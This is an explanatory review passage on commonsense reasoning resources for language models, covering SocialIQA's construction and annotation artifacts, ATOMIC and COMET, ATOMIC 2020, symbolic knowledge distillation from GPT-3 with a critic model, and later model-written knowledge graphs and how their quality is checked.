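The score of BERT-large, the larger version of a language model Google released in 2018, fell by 11 points even though it had almost as many training questions as before. The extra check by five workers should have made the test easier, if anything, by removing unclear questions, so the style filter probably caused most of the drop. If so, part of SocialIQA's difficulty in 2019 came from how its questions were selected, and its development and test questions are harder than its training questions.

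Filtering of this kind removes questions that models get right. Models tend to be marked wrong when the gold answer is mistaken, so questions with mistaken answers are more likely than others to survive, which makes the five extra workers more important.

ATOMIC's events were already divided into training, development and test sets, and SocialIQA puts each context in the same set as its event. A model therefore can't do well on the test by memorizing a training question about the same event. This also applies to a model trained on ATOMIC, provided it used only ATOMIC's training events.

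The test questions are not public, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out. They and the 2022 study both used the 1,954 development questions instead.

### How well people do

In the early version of the paper, the team reported human accuracy as 100% because the gold answer was whatever most workers had chosen, so the figure was true by definition and uninformative. For the published version, the team had people answer 900 development and 900 test questions in a separate task. They chose the gold answer 86.9% of the time on the development questions and 84.4% on the test questions. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be chance.

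Even after all the checks, people disagreed with the gold answer about one time in seven. Some were no doubt careless, and some questions probably have more than one defensible answer. We cannot tell from the human score how much each cause contributed, so a careful reader might score higher.

### What models could do in 2019

Sap and colleagues tested three language models: OpenAI's first GPT, with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and two versions of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million. They fine-tuned each one on SocialIQA's training questions.

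The models did not see the three options side by side. For each option, the model read the context, the question and that answer as a single piece of text and condensed it into a list of numbers, $h$. BERT-large's list has 1,024 entries. A small added network then turned the list into a single score:

$$l = W_2 \tanh(W_1 h + b_1)$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b_1$ are numbers that the network learns during fine-tuning. The softmax, a standard formula, converts the three scores into probabilities, and the model's answer is the option with the highest probability.

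On the early version's test questions, GPT scored 72.5%, the smaller BERT 74.9% and BERT-large 77.0%. On the published version, the best model reached 66.0% on the development questions and about 65% on the test questions, roughly 20 points below human accuracy.

The team then removed parts of the input to see how much BERT-large depended on each one.

| What BERT-large could read | Accuracy on development questions |
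|---|---|
| Context, question and answers | 66.0% |
| Question and answers | 52.7% |
| Context and answers | 52.1% |
| Answers only | 45.5% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 33.3% |

Removing either the context or the question lowered BERT-large's accuracy by 13 to 14 points, so the full model used both. But given only the answers, it still beat chance by 12 points, more than a third of the full model's lead over chance, so the answers still contain artifacts.

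BERT-large scored 52.1% without seeing the question. If every distractor came from question switching, all three options would be sensible answers to some question about the context, and a model that could not see the question should do little better than guessing. The higher score suggests that many distractors are handwritten, that the question-switching answers also contain patterns that give them away, or both.

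These results do not show how much question switching helped. To measure that, the team would have needed a second set of questions with only handwritten distractors. The comparison of tone is therefore the most direct evidence that the method reduced artifacts.

Models that have not trained on SocialIQA gain almost nothing from the artifacts. Hoffmann and colleagues tested six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, by taking the answer whose text each model assigned the highest probability, without the context or question. The models scored between 35.5% and 36.9%, close to chance, and the largest did no better than the smaller ones. Always choosing the longest answer was no better than chance either.

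The same shortcut worked much better on some other tests. The largest model scored 57.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a short passage continues, where chance is 25%. It scored 73.2% on PIQA, a two-choice test about physical tasks.

SocialIQA's right answers therefore do not sound more natural than its wrong ones. The artifacts that BERT-large exploited are probably specific to this dataset, and a model has to see many of its questions to learn them. These artifacts are therefore more likely to have raised the scores of models fine-tuned on SocialIQA than those of models that never trained on it.

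### Which mistakes the models made

Sap and colleagues describe two common mistakes in BERT-large's answers, one of which is choosing something that happens at the wrong time. When asked what Casey will want to do next after becoming the first female president of her class, BERT-large chose convincing the students to vote for her, which she must already have done. In another case, Remy is checking in with a hotel's concierge, and the model chose arriving at the hotel.

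The other mistake is answering about the wrong person. In one example, Aubrey, who is older and stronger, loses to Alex at arm wrestling, and the question is how Alex feels. BERT-large chose "ashamed", which fits Aubrey, instead of the gold answer, "boastful". In a similar example, Taylor gets more time for a paper, and the question is how others would feel. Two of the options, being thankful to the teacher and being happy to have more time, describe Taylor.

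Question switching usually changes the same two things, time and person, so the test makes these errors more likely. The errors show that BERT-large often failed to keep track of who did what and when. They are weaker evidence of how often a model would make such mistakes in ordinary use, where it isn't given tempting answers about the wrong person.

The team also compared accuracy across the six question types, but its accounts conflict. The paper's text lists effects, descriptions and wants as the harder types, and motivations and needs as the easier ones. A later caption to the chart of these results also lists wants and descriptions as harder, but puts effects among the easier types, along with motivations.

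The early version probably explains the conflict. Its text about which question types are hard is nearly identical, but its caption lists effects as hard. The team seems to have updated the chart and caption when the questions changed but left the old text in place. If so, the later caption is the one to trust, and effect questions were among the easier ones for BERT-large. In both accounts, motivations were easier and descriptions harder.

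The ranking is uncertain. The development set has only 218 effect questions, so a model's accuracy on them has a margin of error of about six points. The ranking also varies between models. When Sap and colleagues gave 35 worked examples to GPT-3 in 2022, it did relatively well on motivations and on effects on PersonX but worst on needs, which the text of the 2019 paper had listed among the easier types.

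## How does a language model learn to produce if-then inferences?

Sap and colleagues trained neural networks on ATOMIC to write inferences for events that the graph lacks. A network receives an event, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", and one of the nine relations, such as oReact. It has to write a fitting phrase, such as "flattered".

The team used 80% of the events for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. Events with the same first two content words went into the same set. For example, if "PersonX drinks coffee at home" was in the training set, "PersonX drinks coffee at work" could not be in the test set.

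### The first models

The models in the ATOMIC paper were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it as a list of numbers. An encoder summarizes the event this way, and a decoder starts from that summary and writes the inference word by word. The networks did not have to learn English from ATOMIC alone, because each word entered as a list of numbers that earlier systems, GloVe and ELMo, had learned from general text.

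The simplest design had a separate encoder and decoder for each of the nine relations. The other designs shared encoders between similar relations, so that what a network learned about events from one relation could help with another. The best of them had one encoder for the four voluntary relations (intents, needs and the two kinds of want) and one for the five involuntary relations.

Each model generated ten inferences per event and relation, and crowdworkers marked those they thought were valid. They accepted 45.3% from the nine separate networks and 47.9% from the voluntary and involuntary design. Sharing encoders by person (X or others) gave 46.4%, and sharing by time (before or after the event) gave 46.8%. Most of the voluntary and involuntary design's advantage over the separate networks came from X's intentions, where acceptance rose from 51.7% to 61.3%, and X's feelings, where it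 rose from 63.6% to 71.2%.

Workers accepted 86.2% of ATOMIC's own entries but far fewer of the inferences from any of the four models. The models did worst on effects on other people, where workers accepted only 26.5% of the best model's inferences. Copying the answers from the most similar training event beat the networks on BLEU for how others feel and what happens to them. BLEU is an automatic score based on how many words and short word sequences match the human answers.

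### How COMET works

In *COMET*, short for "commonsense transformers", Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) replaced the recurrent networks with a pretrained language model. They started from the parameters of OpenAI's first GPT, which could already continue a piece of text, so they rewrote each triple as a text to continue.

One of their examples is the triple "PersonX goes to the mall, xIntent, to buy clothes". The model receives it as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

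1. the event, "PersonX goes to the mall"
2. some filler tokens
3. one token for the relation, xIntent
4. the inference, "to buy clothes"

GPT had no token for xIntent, so the team added a new token for each of the nine relations. GPT represents every token as a list of 768 numbers. The lists for the new tokens started out random, and training adjusted them until they were useful.

The sequence then passes through 12 layers called transformer blocks. The main operation in each block is attention, which lets every position in the sequence take in information from the positions before it:

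$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For each token, the block computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these lists for all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a query or key. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. When COMET writes the first word of an inference, it can therefore draw on both "mall" and xIntent. If xNeed replaced xIntent, COMET could write something else, such as "to drive there".

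During training, the model tries to predict each token of the inference from everything before it. Bosselut and colleagues train it to minimize this loss, a number that measures how badly it did:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in o} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $o$ is the set of positions that the inference occupies. If the model gives "to" a probability of 0.6, "buy" 0.2 and "clothes" 0.1, the loss is 0.51 + 1.61 + 2.30 = 4.42. If training raises the probability of "clothes" to 0.4, the loss falls to 3.04. The sum leaves out the event and the relation because the user always supplies them.

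The team trained on about 710,000 triples in batches of 64 for up to 50,000 steps, or about four and a half passes through the data.

The trained model takes only an event and a relation token as input. Given "X offers Y a position" and oWant, COMET generated "to accept the job". It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one ("to"), adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence until the phrase is finished. Because the event is ordinary text, it can contain names instead of placeholders, as in the team's example "Tom asked Jessica if he could use her car".

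A single COMET model handles all nine relations. Grouping the relations, which had helped the recurrent networks, did not help COMET. With extra tokens marking whether a relation was voluntary, whom it concerned and whether it came before or after the event, the share of inferences that workers accepted fell from 56.5% to 53.6%.

### How many of COMET's inferences people accepted

Bosselut and colleagues tested COMET in the same way as the recurrent networks. For each of 100 random test events, COMET wrote ten candidate inferences for each of the nine relations. Five crowdworkers marked the valid ones in each list of ten, which gave 45,000 judgments. The workers accepted 56.5% of COMET's inferences, 8.5 percentage points more than they accepted from the best recurrent network.

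The inferences a model produces depend heavily on decoding, the method for turning its probabilities into a phrase. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and produces one phrase. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial phrases at every step and produces a list of phrases. Random sampling draws each token from the five or ten most probable.

| Source of the inferences | Candidates per question | Judged valid |
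|---|---|---|
| COMET, greedy decoding | 1 | 77.5% |
| COMET, beam search | 2 | 63.3% |
| COMET, beam search | 5 | 57.6% |
| COMET, beam search | 10 | 56.5% |
| COMET, sampling from the top 5 tokens | 5 | 53.3% |
| COMET, sampling from the top 10 tokens | 10 | 43.6% |
| ATOMIC's own entries | varies | 86.2% |

Greedy decoding scores best partly because it produces only one answer. The beam search figures average over a whole list of answers, and a model's first answer is usually better than its tenth.

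The answer "none" adds to the gap. When an event affects nobody else, the right answer for oReact is "none". A list of ten different phrases can contain "none" only once, so at least nine of the ten are wrong. With greedy decoding, the model gives a single answer, so it can write "none" and get full marks. The scores for each relation fit this explanation. Moving from ten candidates to one raised scores by 33 points on average for the three relations about other people, but by only 15 for the six about PersonX.

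The 77.5% and 86.2% figures are not strictly comparable, because workers judged each greedy answer on its own, with a yes or a no, but picked ATOMIC's entries from a list. They may have been more lenient when judging a single phrase.

The 77.5% figure applies when a program needs only one likely inference. If it needs the full range of likely inferences, or is meant to extend the graph, the figure is likely to be closer to 56.5%, and Bosselut and colleagues suggest having people check the output.

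### What pretraining and extra data contribute

The team also trained a copy of COMET that started from random parameters instead of GPT's. Workers accepted 49.5% of its inferences, so pretraining accounts for seven points of COMET's acceptance rate. The transformer design seems to have contributed little, since this copy beat the best recurrent network by less than two points, but the comparison slightly favours the recurrent networks because their word lists came from general text.

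Pretraining gives COMET knowledge missing from its training triples, as an example from a version trained on ConceptNet shows. The only training triple about mangoes was that people use them for salsa. COMET still generated that a mango is a fruit, while the same model without pretraining generated that a mango is a spice, which is plausible given the salsa triple.

Bosselut and colleagues trained the model on smaller samples of ATOMIC to find out how much of the data it needs. They measured the results with BLEU and with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Lower perplexity is better.

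| Share of ATOMIC's training triples | Pretrained | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | yes | 23.8 | 5.1 |
| 10% | yes | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| 50% | yes | 11.8 | 14.0 |
| 100% | yes | 11.1 | 14.3 |
| 100% | no | 15.2 | 13.2 |

With a tenth of the training data, the pretrained model scored close to what it reached with the full set, and about as well as the model trained on the full set without pretraining. About 7,000 triples, or 1%, were clearly too few. No people rated the models trained on less data, and BLEU scores are low for valid answers in different words, so the table is only a rough guide to quality.

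### ATOMIC 2020 and the comparison with GPT-3

Hwang and colleagues trained larger COMET models on ATOMIC 2020 and, for comparison, on three other graphs. They started from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and BART (406 million). They also tested two models without training them on any graph. GPT-2 XL received only the event and the relation in plain English, while GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) also received a few worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting).

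For each graph, the team drew 5,000 questions about events or objects that did not appear in the training data. The models answered with greedy decoding. Three workers then rated each answer on the four-point scale the team had used to compare the graphs.

| Model | Training on the graph | ATOMIC 2020 | ATOMIC | ConceptNet | TransOMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 36.6% | 38.3% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
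| GPT-3 | none, a few examples in the prompt | 73.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| COMET (GPT-2 XL) | full | 72.5% | 64.1% | 74.5% | 26.9% |
| COMET (BART) | full | 84.5% | 83.1% | 75.5% | 23.8% |

The BART version beat GPT-3 by 11.5 points with over 430 times fewer parameters. Hwang and colleagues conclude that accurate, explicit knowledge is still valuable when models become very large. But the choice of starting model mattered just as much. The GPT-2 XL version trained on the same million triples but only matched GPT-3.

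Training on ATOMIC 2020 raised GPT-2 XL's score by 36 points, while training on ConceptNet raised it by 24. The larger gain fits the team's aim of collecting knowledge that language models could not already express. Training on TransOMCS, a noisy graph that a program extracted from text, made GPT-2 XL slightly worse, even though it supplied 5.4 million training triples.

Format accounted for part of GPT-3's deficit. Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, observed that GPT-3 tended to copy its input or write unnecessary full sentences. When prompted for what someone who wants to learn to sing will want next, GPT-3 wrote "to learn how to play an instrument", which the judges rejected, while COMET wrote "to take voice lessons". GPT-3 had surely learned that singers take lessons, so a better prompt might have produced a similar answer.

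Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human judgments in this comparison. Judges rated GPT-3 and the GPT-2 XL version of COMET almost equally, at 73.0% and 72.5%, but COMET's BLEU score was 24.8 against GPT-3's 15.3. A model trained on ATOMIC 2020 learns the crowdworkers' phrasing as well as their knowledge, and both raise its BLEU score.

### Do the models only reuse phrases?

A model could do well on these tests by learning a stock of common phrases, such as "happy" or "to thank PersonX", and attaching a suitable one to each new event. COMET's novelty figures suggest that this happens a lot. Every triple it generated for the test was new because the events were new, but only 9.7% of the inferences were phrases that did not occur in the training data.

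Even that novelty figure may be too high. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Commonsense Knowledge Graph Reasoning by Selection or Generation?*, checked COMET's 900 greedy answers for ATOMIC and found 868 of them, or 96.4%, in the training data. The other 32 had close equivalents there. They explain that the original count treated "being hungry" and "Being hungry" as different phrases, and that most of the novelty disappeared once they ignored capitalization.

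One paper concludes that a program should choose from the phrases already in the graph instead of writing its own. Choosing is easier to score automatically, and it can't add garbled or offensive phrases to those already in the graph. The paper's best such system ranked a crowdworker's answer in the top ten of about 300,000 phrases 55.7% of the time.

People vary their phrases much more than COMET does. In ATOMIC, more than a quarter of the triples end in a phrase that occurs nowhere else in the graph. Greedy decoding exaggerates the difference because it always picks the most probable next word, which tends to be a common one.

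Even when COMET reuses a stock phrase, it still has to choose one that fits the event. It matches "to accept the job" to a job offer and "to thank PersonX" to a gift, though it had not trained on either event. The weakness of reusing phrases is more likely to show when an event calls for something specific that no stock phrase covers, such as travel papers for a newly adopted cat.

Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, tested how much a model's inferences depend on phrases in its training data. They trained GPT-2 XL on ATOMIC, ConceptNet and TupleKB, a collection of science facts. The model scored much better on test triples whose inference also appeared in the training data, attached to a different event or object. As the team removed more of the training triples containing those inferences, scores on the familiar inferences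 fell, while scores on unfamiliar ones stayed roughly the same.

They also tested whether a model learns a general skill that carries over from one graph to another. Training on two graphs first did not help the model learn the third, even when it saw only 1% of the third graph's data. A model could learn all three graphs at once with almost no drop in performance, but training on each graph seemed to help only with that graph.

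These scores come from METEOR, another measure of overlap with human answers. Unusual phrases are harder to match word for word than common ones, so the measure probably causes some of the gap. This affects the finding about transfer less, because that finding compares scores on the same test questions.

Da and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after training T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on only three examples for each of ATOMIC 2020's 23 relations, or 69 triples in all. Judges accepted 75.7% of its inferences, against 86.4% for the same model trained on over a million triples. The 69 triples contain very few phrases the model could reuse, so nearly everything it wrote must have come from pretraining. Da and colleagues argue that training on the graph mainly teaches a model an "interface" to what it has already learned, an idea that Hwang and colleagues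 had also suggested.

Two further results support this view. Da and colleagues compared T5's parameters before and after training on small samples. The attention layers that help write the output changed most, while the feed-forward layers, where other research suggests models store facts, changed little.

They also replaced the new relation tokens with ordinary English, so that oReact became "As a result of [the event], others would feel". With 30 examples per relation, this raised BLEU from 18.1 to 31.9. When they gave each relation another relation's phrase, the score dropped to 15.6. The model was evidently using the meaning of the words, which it had learned before it saw any triples. Bosselut and colleagues had found almost no difference between tokens and English on ConceptNet, but they had 100,000 training triples, enough for a model to learn what a new token means.

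Wang, Ilievski and colleagues provide some evidence for the same view. In one experiment, they froze all of GPT-2 XL's parameters and trained only small modules added between its layers. This method scored exactly as well on ATOMIC as retraining the whole model.

The interface explanation fits some models better than others. With the same 69 examples, judges accepted only 40.1% of GPT-2 XL's inferences, hardly more than the 36.6% they accepted without fine-tuning. Training on the full graph raised this to 72.5%. Either the full graph taught GPT-2 XL far more than an output format, or the model needed far more examples to learn the format. The 2019 COMET model was smaller still, with 117 million parameters, and probably learned more of its phrases from ATOMIC than T5-11B did. As pretrained models improve, a graph such as ATOMIC should matter less as a source of knowledge.

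### After GPT-3

COMET outperformed GPT-3 in 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT. By 2023, West, Le Bras and colleagues were describing the commonsense ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "remarkable" in *NovaCOMET*, and they trained their own knowledge model on inferences that ChatGPT had written. They still wanted a separate model because outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so they can't tell whether its test score reflects ability or leaked test questions.

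COMET can only generate inferences from an event and one of a fixed set of relations, and it does so even when the relation is irrelevant to the event. NovaCOMET instead uses questions in plain English, such as "What will happen next?", and is trained to fill in randomly hidden parts of the situation, question or answer. In one example, the answer is "Hamilton", and the model has to fill in that the situation concerns "Broadway" shows and that the question asks for the "most popular" one. This training also lets the model reason backwards from an outcome to a situation that would explain it.

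In some later work, smaller models trained for the task still score higher than general ones. *CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on an expanded ATOMIC, and it beat ChatGPT on every automatic measure of ATOMIC 2020 inference. But automatic measures favour models that have learned the crowdworkers' phrasing, as the GPT-3 comparison showed, so this is weak evidence of which model writes better inferences.

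*COMET-M* (2023) addresses the original COMET's tendency to mix up events when a sentence describes several. A version trained on inferences about one chosen event in each sentence did better, and human judges rated 69% of its inferences as always likely. The paper also notes that ChatGPT's inferences stayed close to what the sentence already said. Such cautious inferences are rarely wrong, but they add little to what the reader already knows from the sentence.

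Researchers still use the BART-based COMET as a baseline. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025) tests how well it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge which statements are plausible. A knowledge model can do this because the probabilities it uses to write an inference can also score one that someone else wrote.

New training methods still draw on ATOMIC 2020. *Sentence Splitter* turns triples into sentences such as "To drive a car one needs to obtain a license" and trains a T5 model to find the inference, in this case "to obtain a license". The model got 96% of 1,000 such sentences exactly right, and 84 of 100 ordinary sentences from outside ATOMIC 2020. It could then split ordinary text in the same way to create training data for a second model, without anyone writing more triples.

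This pretraining helped when there were few training examples. The second model was pretrained on 3,000 sentences and then trained on just 30 examples of ATOMIC 2020 inference. It scored 27.5 on ROUGE, which also measures overlap with human answers, compared with 20.7 for a model pretrained on randomly cut sentences. T5-11B scored about 50 on a similar measure after training on the whole graph, so a large set of human-written triples still improves the match with human answers considerably.

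## Can a language model write the knowledge base itself?

Paying people to write triples is expensive. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* estimates that the 608,936 triples ATOMIC 2020 holds for seven of its relations cost about $40,000. The paper instead uses GPT-3 (the teacher) to write the triples, a second model (the critic) to discard the bad ones, and the rest to train a small language model (the student). The method is called "symbolic" because the knowledge passes from teacher to student as readable text. By 2024 it was common enough to have its own survey, *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, which describes much the same steps for commonsense and factual knowledge in general.

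### How GPT-3 wrote ATOMIC10x

The team first picked 100 good events from ATOMIC 2020. For each request, they showed GPT-3 ten of these at random in a numbered list, with item 11 left blank, and GPT-3 continued the list. Its largest version produced about 165,000 distinct events this way. The paper compares this with 6,200 events in the human-written graph, but that figure is too low for the whole graph, since the original ATOMIC alone had 24,313. West and colleagues later counted 43,958 starting phrases in ATOMIC 2020, which makes GPT-3's collection nearly four times as large.

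To generate the inferences, the team wrote a separate prompt for each relation, with ten finished examples whose wording implied the relation. In the xNeed prompt, the event "X goes jogging" was followed by "Prerequisites: For this to happen, X needed to", and the answer was about wearing running shoes. Each prompt ended with an event that had no answer, which GPT-3 then wrote. The team used ordinary names because GPT-3 wrote better inferences about a named person than about "X", and put the placeholders back afterwards.

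The team asked for ten inferences per event and relation, nearly 12 million in all. The largest GPT-3 model would have cost too much, so a smaller version, Curie, wrote the inferences. After the team removed duplicates and fragments, 6.46 million triples remained. They named the result ATOMIC10x because it has about ten times as many triples as ATOMIC 2020 for the same relations. Generating it cost about $6,000, or a tenth of a cent per triple, compared with more than six cents for the human-written ones.

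The seven relations are HinderedBy and the six about PersonX, so ATOMIC10x does not cover how other people feel, what they want or what happens to them.

In ordinary knowledge distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible answer. It minimizes

$$H(T, S) = -\sum_{a} T(a)\,\log S(a)$$

where $T(a)$ and $S(a)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an answer $a$, and the sum runs over all possible answers. For free text, any string at all is a possible answer, so nobody can compute the sum. But the sum is an average over the teacher's answers, and an average can be estimated from a sample:

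$$H(T, S) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log S(a_i)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_N$ are the teacher's answers, so training the student on them approximates distillation. This requires only GPT-3's text, not its full probabilities, which were unavailable. It also lets the critic remove samples that the student shouldn't learn from.

### What the critic gains and what it costs

Crowdworkers rated 10,000 of the new triples, one worker per triple, on the scale that Hwang and colleagues had used for ATOMIC 2020. The team trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 8,000 of these ratings to predict whether a person would accept a triple. They could make this model, called the critic, more or less strict. Three workers rated each triple in a separate sample to measure the results.

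The last column of the table is an estimate from the other two. It compares each version of ATOMIC10x with the version in the row above, counting a triple as good if raters would accept it.

| Graph | Triples | Accepted | Good triples lost per bad one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020, same seven relations | 0.6 million | 86.8% | |
| ATOMIC10x, no critic | 6.5 million | 78.5% | |
| ATOMIC10x with critic | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 0.7 |
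| stricter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 2 |
| stricter still | 3.0 million | 95.3% | 5 |
| strictest | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 9 |

The critic's first cut removes 1.4 million triples, more than half of them bad, and raises ATOMIC10x's accuracy above that of the human-written graph. The last cut removes half a million triples, about nine in ten of them good, and raises accuracy by 1.1 points. Over the whole range, the critic discards about 2.7 million good triples and 1.3 million bad ones. A program that looks up single entries may need the accuracy of the strictest setting, while one that needs wide coverage would do better with a looser setting.

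Comparing 96.4% with 86.8% favors GPT-3, because the critic filtered only its graph. In a smaller experiment, the team also trained a critic for ATOMIC 2020. When they kept the best 40% of each graph, raters accepted 91.7% of both. GPT-3's graph was clearly better only when they kept 20% or less, and at 20% the comparison used about 60 triples from each graph. So GPT-3's main advantage was quantity, which left plenty of good triples after heavy filtering. The approach also worked with weaker models. In the main test, raters accepted about 72% of the triples from GPT-J and T5-11B, two freely available models, and using a critic to keep 30% of each model's output raised this to roughly 90%.

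Some of the discarded triples described odd events, such as PersonX having a fire in the bath. In others, each half made sense but the two didn't fit together, as when X cannot find his shirt and as a result is wearing a shirt. To see which kind the critic caught, the team scored how well it ranked good triples above bad ones. A random ranking scored 79.3, a critic that judged the event and the inference separately scored 87.1, and the full critic scored 94.0. About half of the full critic's improvement over random ranking therefore came from spotting bad phrases, and the rest from checking whether the inference follows from the event.

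The paper also claims that ATOMIC10x is more diverse, but the evidence is mixed. It counts an inference as distinct if its wording overlaps little with the other inferences for the same event and relation. By that measure, ATOMIC10x has 4.38 million distinct entries and the human-written graph has 0.56 million. But different events often get the same inference. ATOMIC10x has five times as many triples as the whole of ATOMIC 2020, yet only 45% more distinct inferences when repeats across events are counted once.

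The model-written triples are most repetitive when they describe feelings. The more than one million xReact triples share about 2,000 phrases, so each phrase appears about 500 times on average. Crowdworkers used about 12,000 phrases in 62,424 triples. The human-written graph also has more distinct phrases describing character (11,000 to 8,000), despite having far fewer triples.

### Did the student surpass its teacher?

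The student model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The team tested it on 1,000 questions, each pairing an event from ATOMIC 2020's test set with a relation. Three crowdworkers rated each model's inference.

| Model | What it learned from | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | no triples | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | examples in the prompt | 73.3% |
| COMET (GPT-2 XL) | ATOMIC 2020 | 81.5% |
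| Student | ATOMIC10x, no critic | 78.4% |
| Student | ATOMIC10x, 4.4 million triples | 82.9% |
| Student | ATOMIC10x, 2.5 million triples | 87.5% |

The best student beat GPT-3 by 14 points, nine of which came from the critic. The other five are harder to explain, because they remain when the student learns from GPT-3's raw output, mistakes included. The team suggests that some of the mistakes are lost during training, and that a model trained for one task has an advantage over a general one. Format may also matter, as it did in GPT-3's earlier comparison with COMET.

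The team left out the obvious comparison, GPT-3 combined with the critic, because the critic might reject every inference for some questions and leave no answer. They could have avoided this by having the critic pick the best of ten inferences. Without that test, the result shows only that a small model trained on filtered text beats a large model's unfiltered text. The paper also calls the student 100 times smaller than its teacher, but that figure refers to the largest GPT-3 model, which wrote only the events.

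The comparison with human-written data is also incomplete. The student beat a COMET model built on GPT-2 XL, but the team didn't test it against the BART version, which had given Hwang and colleagues much better results. The student trained on 2.5 million higher-quality triples did better than the one trained on all 6.5 million, which shows that quality can outweigh quantity.

### Smaller writers and open questions

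Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *I2D2*, asked whether a small model could also write commonsense knowledge. They used GPT-2 XL to write generics, which are general statements such as "A board game should have at least two players." Generics aren't if-then triples, but many of the prompts resembled them. The team turned ATOMIC's events into goals, such as getting better at chess, and had the model continue phrases like "Before you" or "In order to".

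GPT-2 XL tends to ramble, so the team limited it during generation to at most one function word, such as "in" or "of", and no connectives, such as "although". It generated about 16 million statements from 1.6 million prompts. A critic model trained on about 12,000 human judgments selected the good ones, and the team fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on those and repeated the process. Raters judged 45% of the unfiltered statements valid in the first round, 58% in the second and 62% in the third.

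With the critic, the figure rose above 90%, compared with 82% for an instruction-trained GPT-3. This comparison again favours the system with a critic; unfiltered, the small model was about 20 points behind GPT-3. I2D2 also used GPT-3 to expand its list of topics, so it still depended partly on the large model.

West and colleagues trained NovaCOMET on NovATOMIC, a collection of about 2.2 million entries that uses plain questions instead of relations. OpenAI's models wrote the collection for less than $400. Over 90% of its inferences are distinct, compared with 13.5% in ATOMIC10x. But some of that variety is of little use, since the most frequent questions include "What time is it?" and "What is the weather like?", which most situations don't give enough information to answer.

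Filtering with the critic made less difference this time. On 100 ATOMIC 2020 questions, raters accepted 84.7% of inferences from the model trained on all the entries and 84.8% from the one trained on filtered entries. Better models wrote the entries, which probably left less to remove, since even a demanding filter kept more than half of them. The critic was also trained on noisy data, 20,000 judgments made by one worker each. In a check on 200 entries, workers' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. With 100 questions, the test could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

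### How recent work checks quality

As models improved, researchers began to let them do the checking as well. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write replies to 1,721 turns of conversation. Each turn got one reply for each of 12 relations from ATOMIC 2020. The xNeed reply, for example, had to reflect what must have happened before the conversation.

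A model then read each reply and ranked the 12 relations by how well they fitted it. GPT-4 ranked the intended relation first for 24% of its own replies and 21% of GPT-3.5's, compared with about 8% expected from guessing. Estecha-Garitagoitia and colleagues call the replies very good, but these rankings are weak evidence of that. Several relations have overlapping definitions, so a good reply may fit more than one, and a reply can fit its relation but be implausible. The researchers leave human annotation to future work.

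*Commonsense on Demand* (2025) also relied mainly on a model to rate how helpful model-written statements were for a reasoning task, with only a small subset checked by hand. *Com²* (2025), a set of reasoning questions built with GPT-4o-mini, used a stricter check in which people answered the questions with the help of cause-and-effect diagrams. They got 92% right on the main set and 90% on the hard one.

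Models can also extend triples that people wrote. Wang, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) added negation to existing if-then collections, producing over two million triples, and found that training on them improved models' handling of negation. According to Papernotes' *Commonsense Knowledge with Negation*, a summary of the work, Llama 3.1 70B inserted the word "not" and a specially trained model judged whether each new triple was valid, invalid or ambiguous. People checked 200 of the insertions and found 99% grammatical, which does not show that the triples are true.

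*PCoKG* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026) adds personality to ATOMIC's events. Three models chose events that different kinds of people might react to differently. Another model wrote an inference as someone with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Two more models exchanged arguments about whether the inference suited the type, and a judge model accepted it or sent it back. This produced 521,316 entries. Three psychology students rated 1,440 of them from 0 to 2, giving averages of 1.63 for fit with the personality type and 1.78 for coherence.

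Reading arguments on both sides may make it harder to tell a plausible answer from an implausible one. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o write arguments for and against answers to 50 SocialIQA questions. People and models then rated how plausible each answer was on a five-point scale. People rated the gold answers about 1.8 points above the distractors without arguments, but only 1.0 point above after reading both arguments. The gap in ratings by OpenAI's models shrank by a similar amount. Anyone checking a model's inferences should probably see them without the model's reasons.

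### Copied errors and missing knowledge

The main objection to this approach is that a model can write down only what it already encodes. If it encodes a mistaken assumption about people, the graph will contain that mistake, and a student model trained on the graph will learn it as fact.

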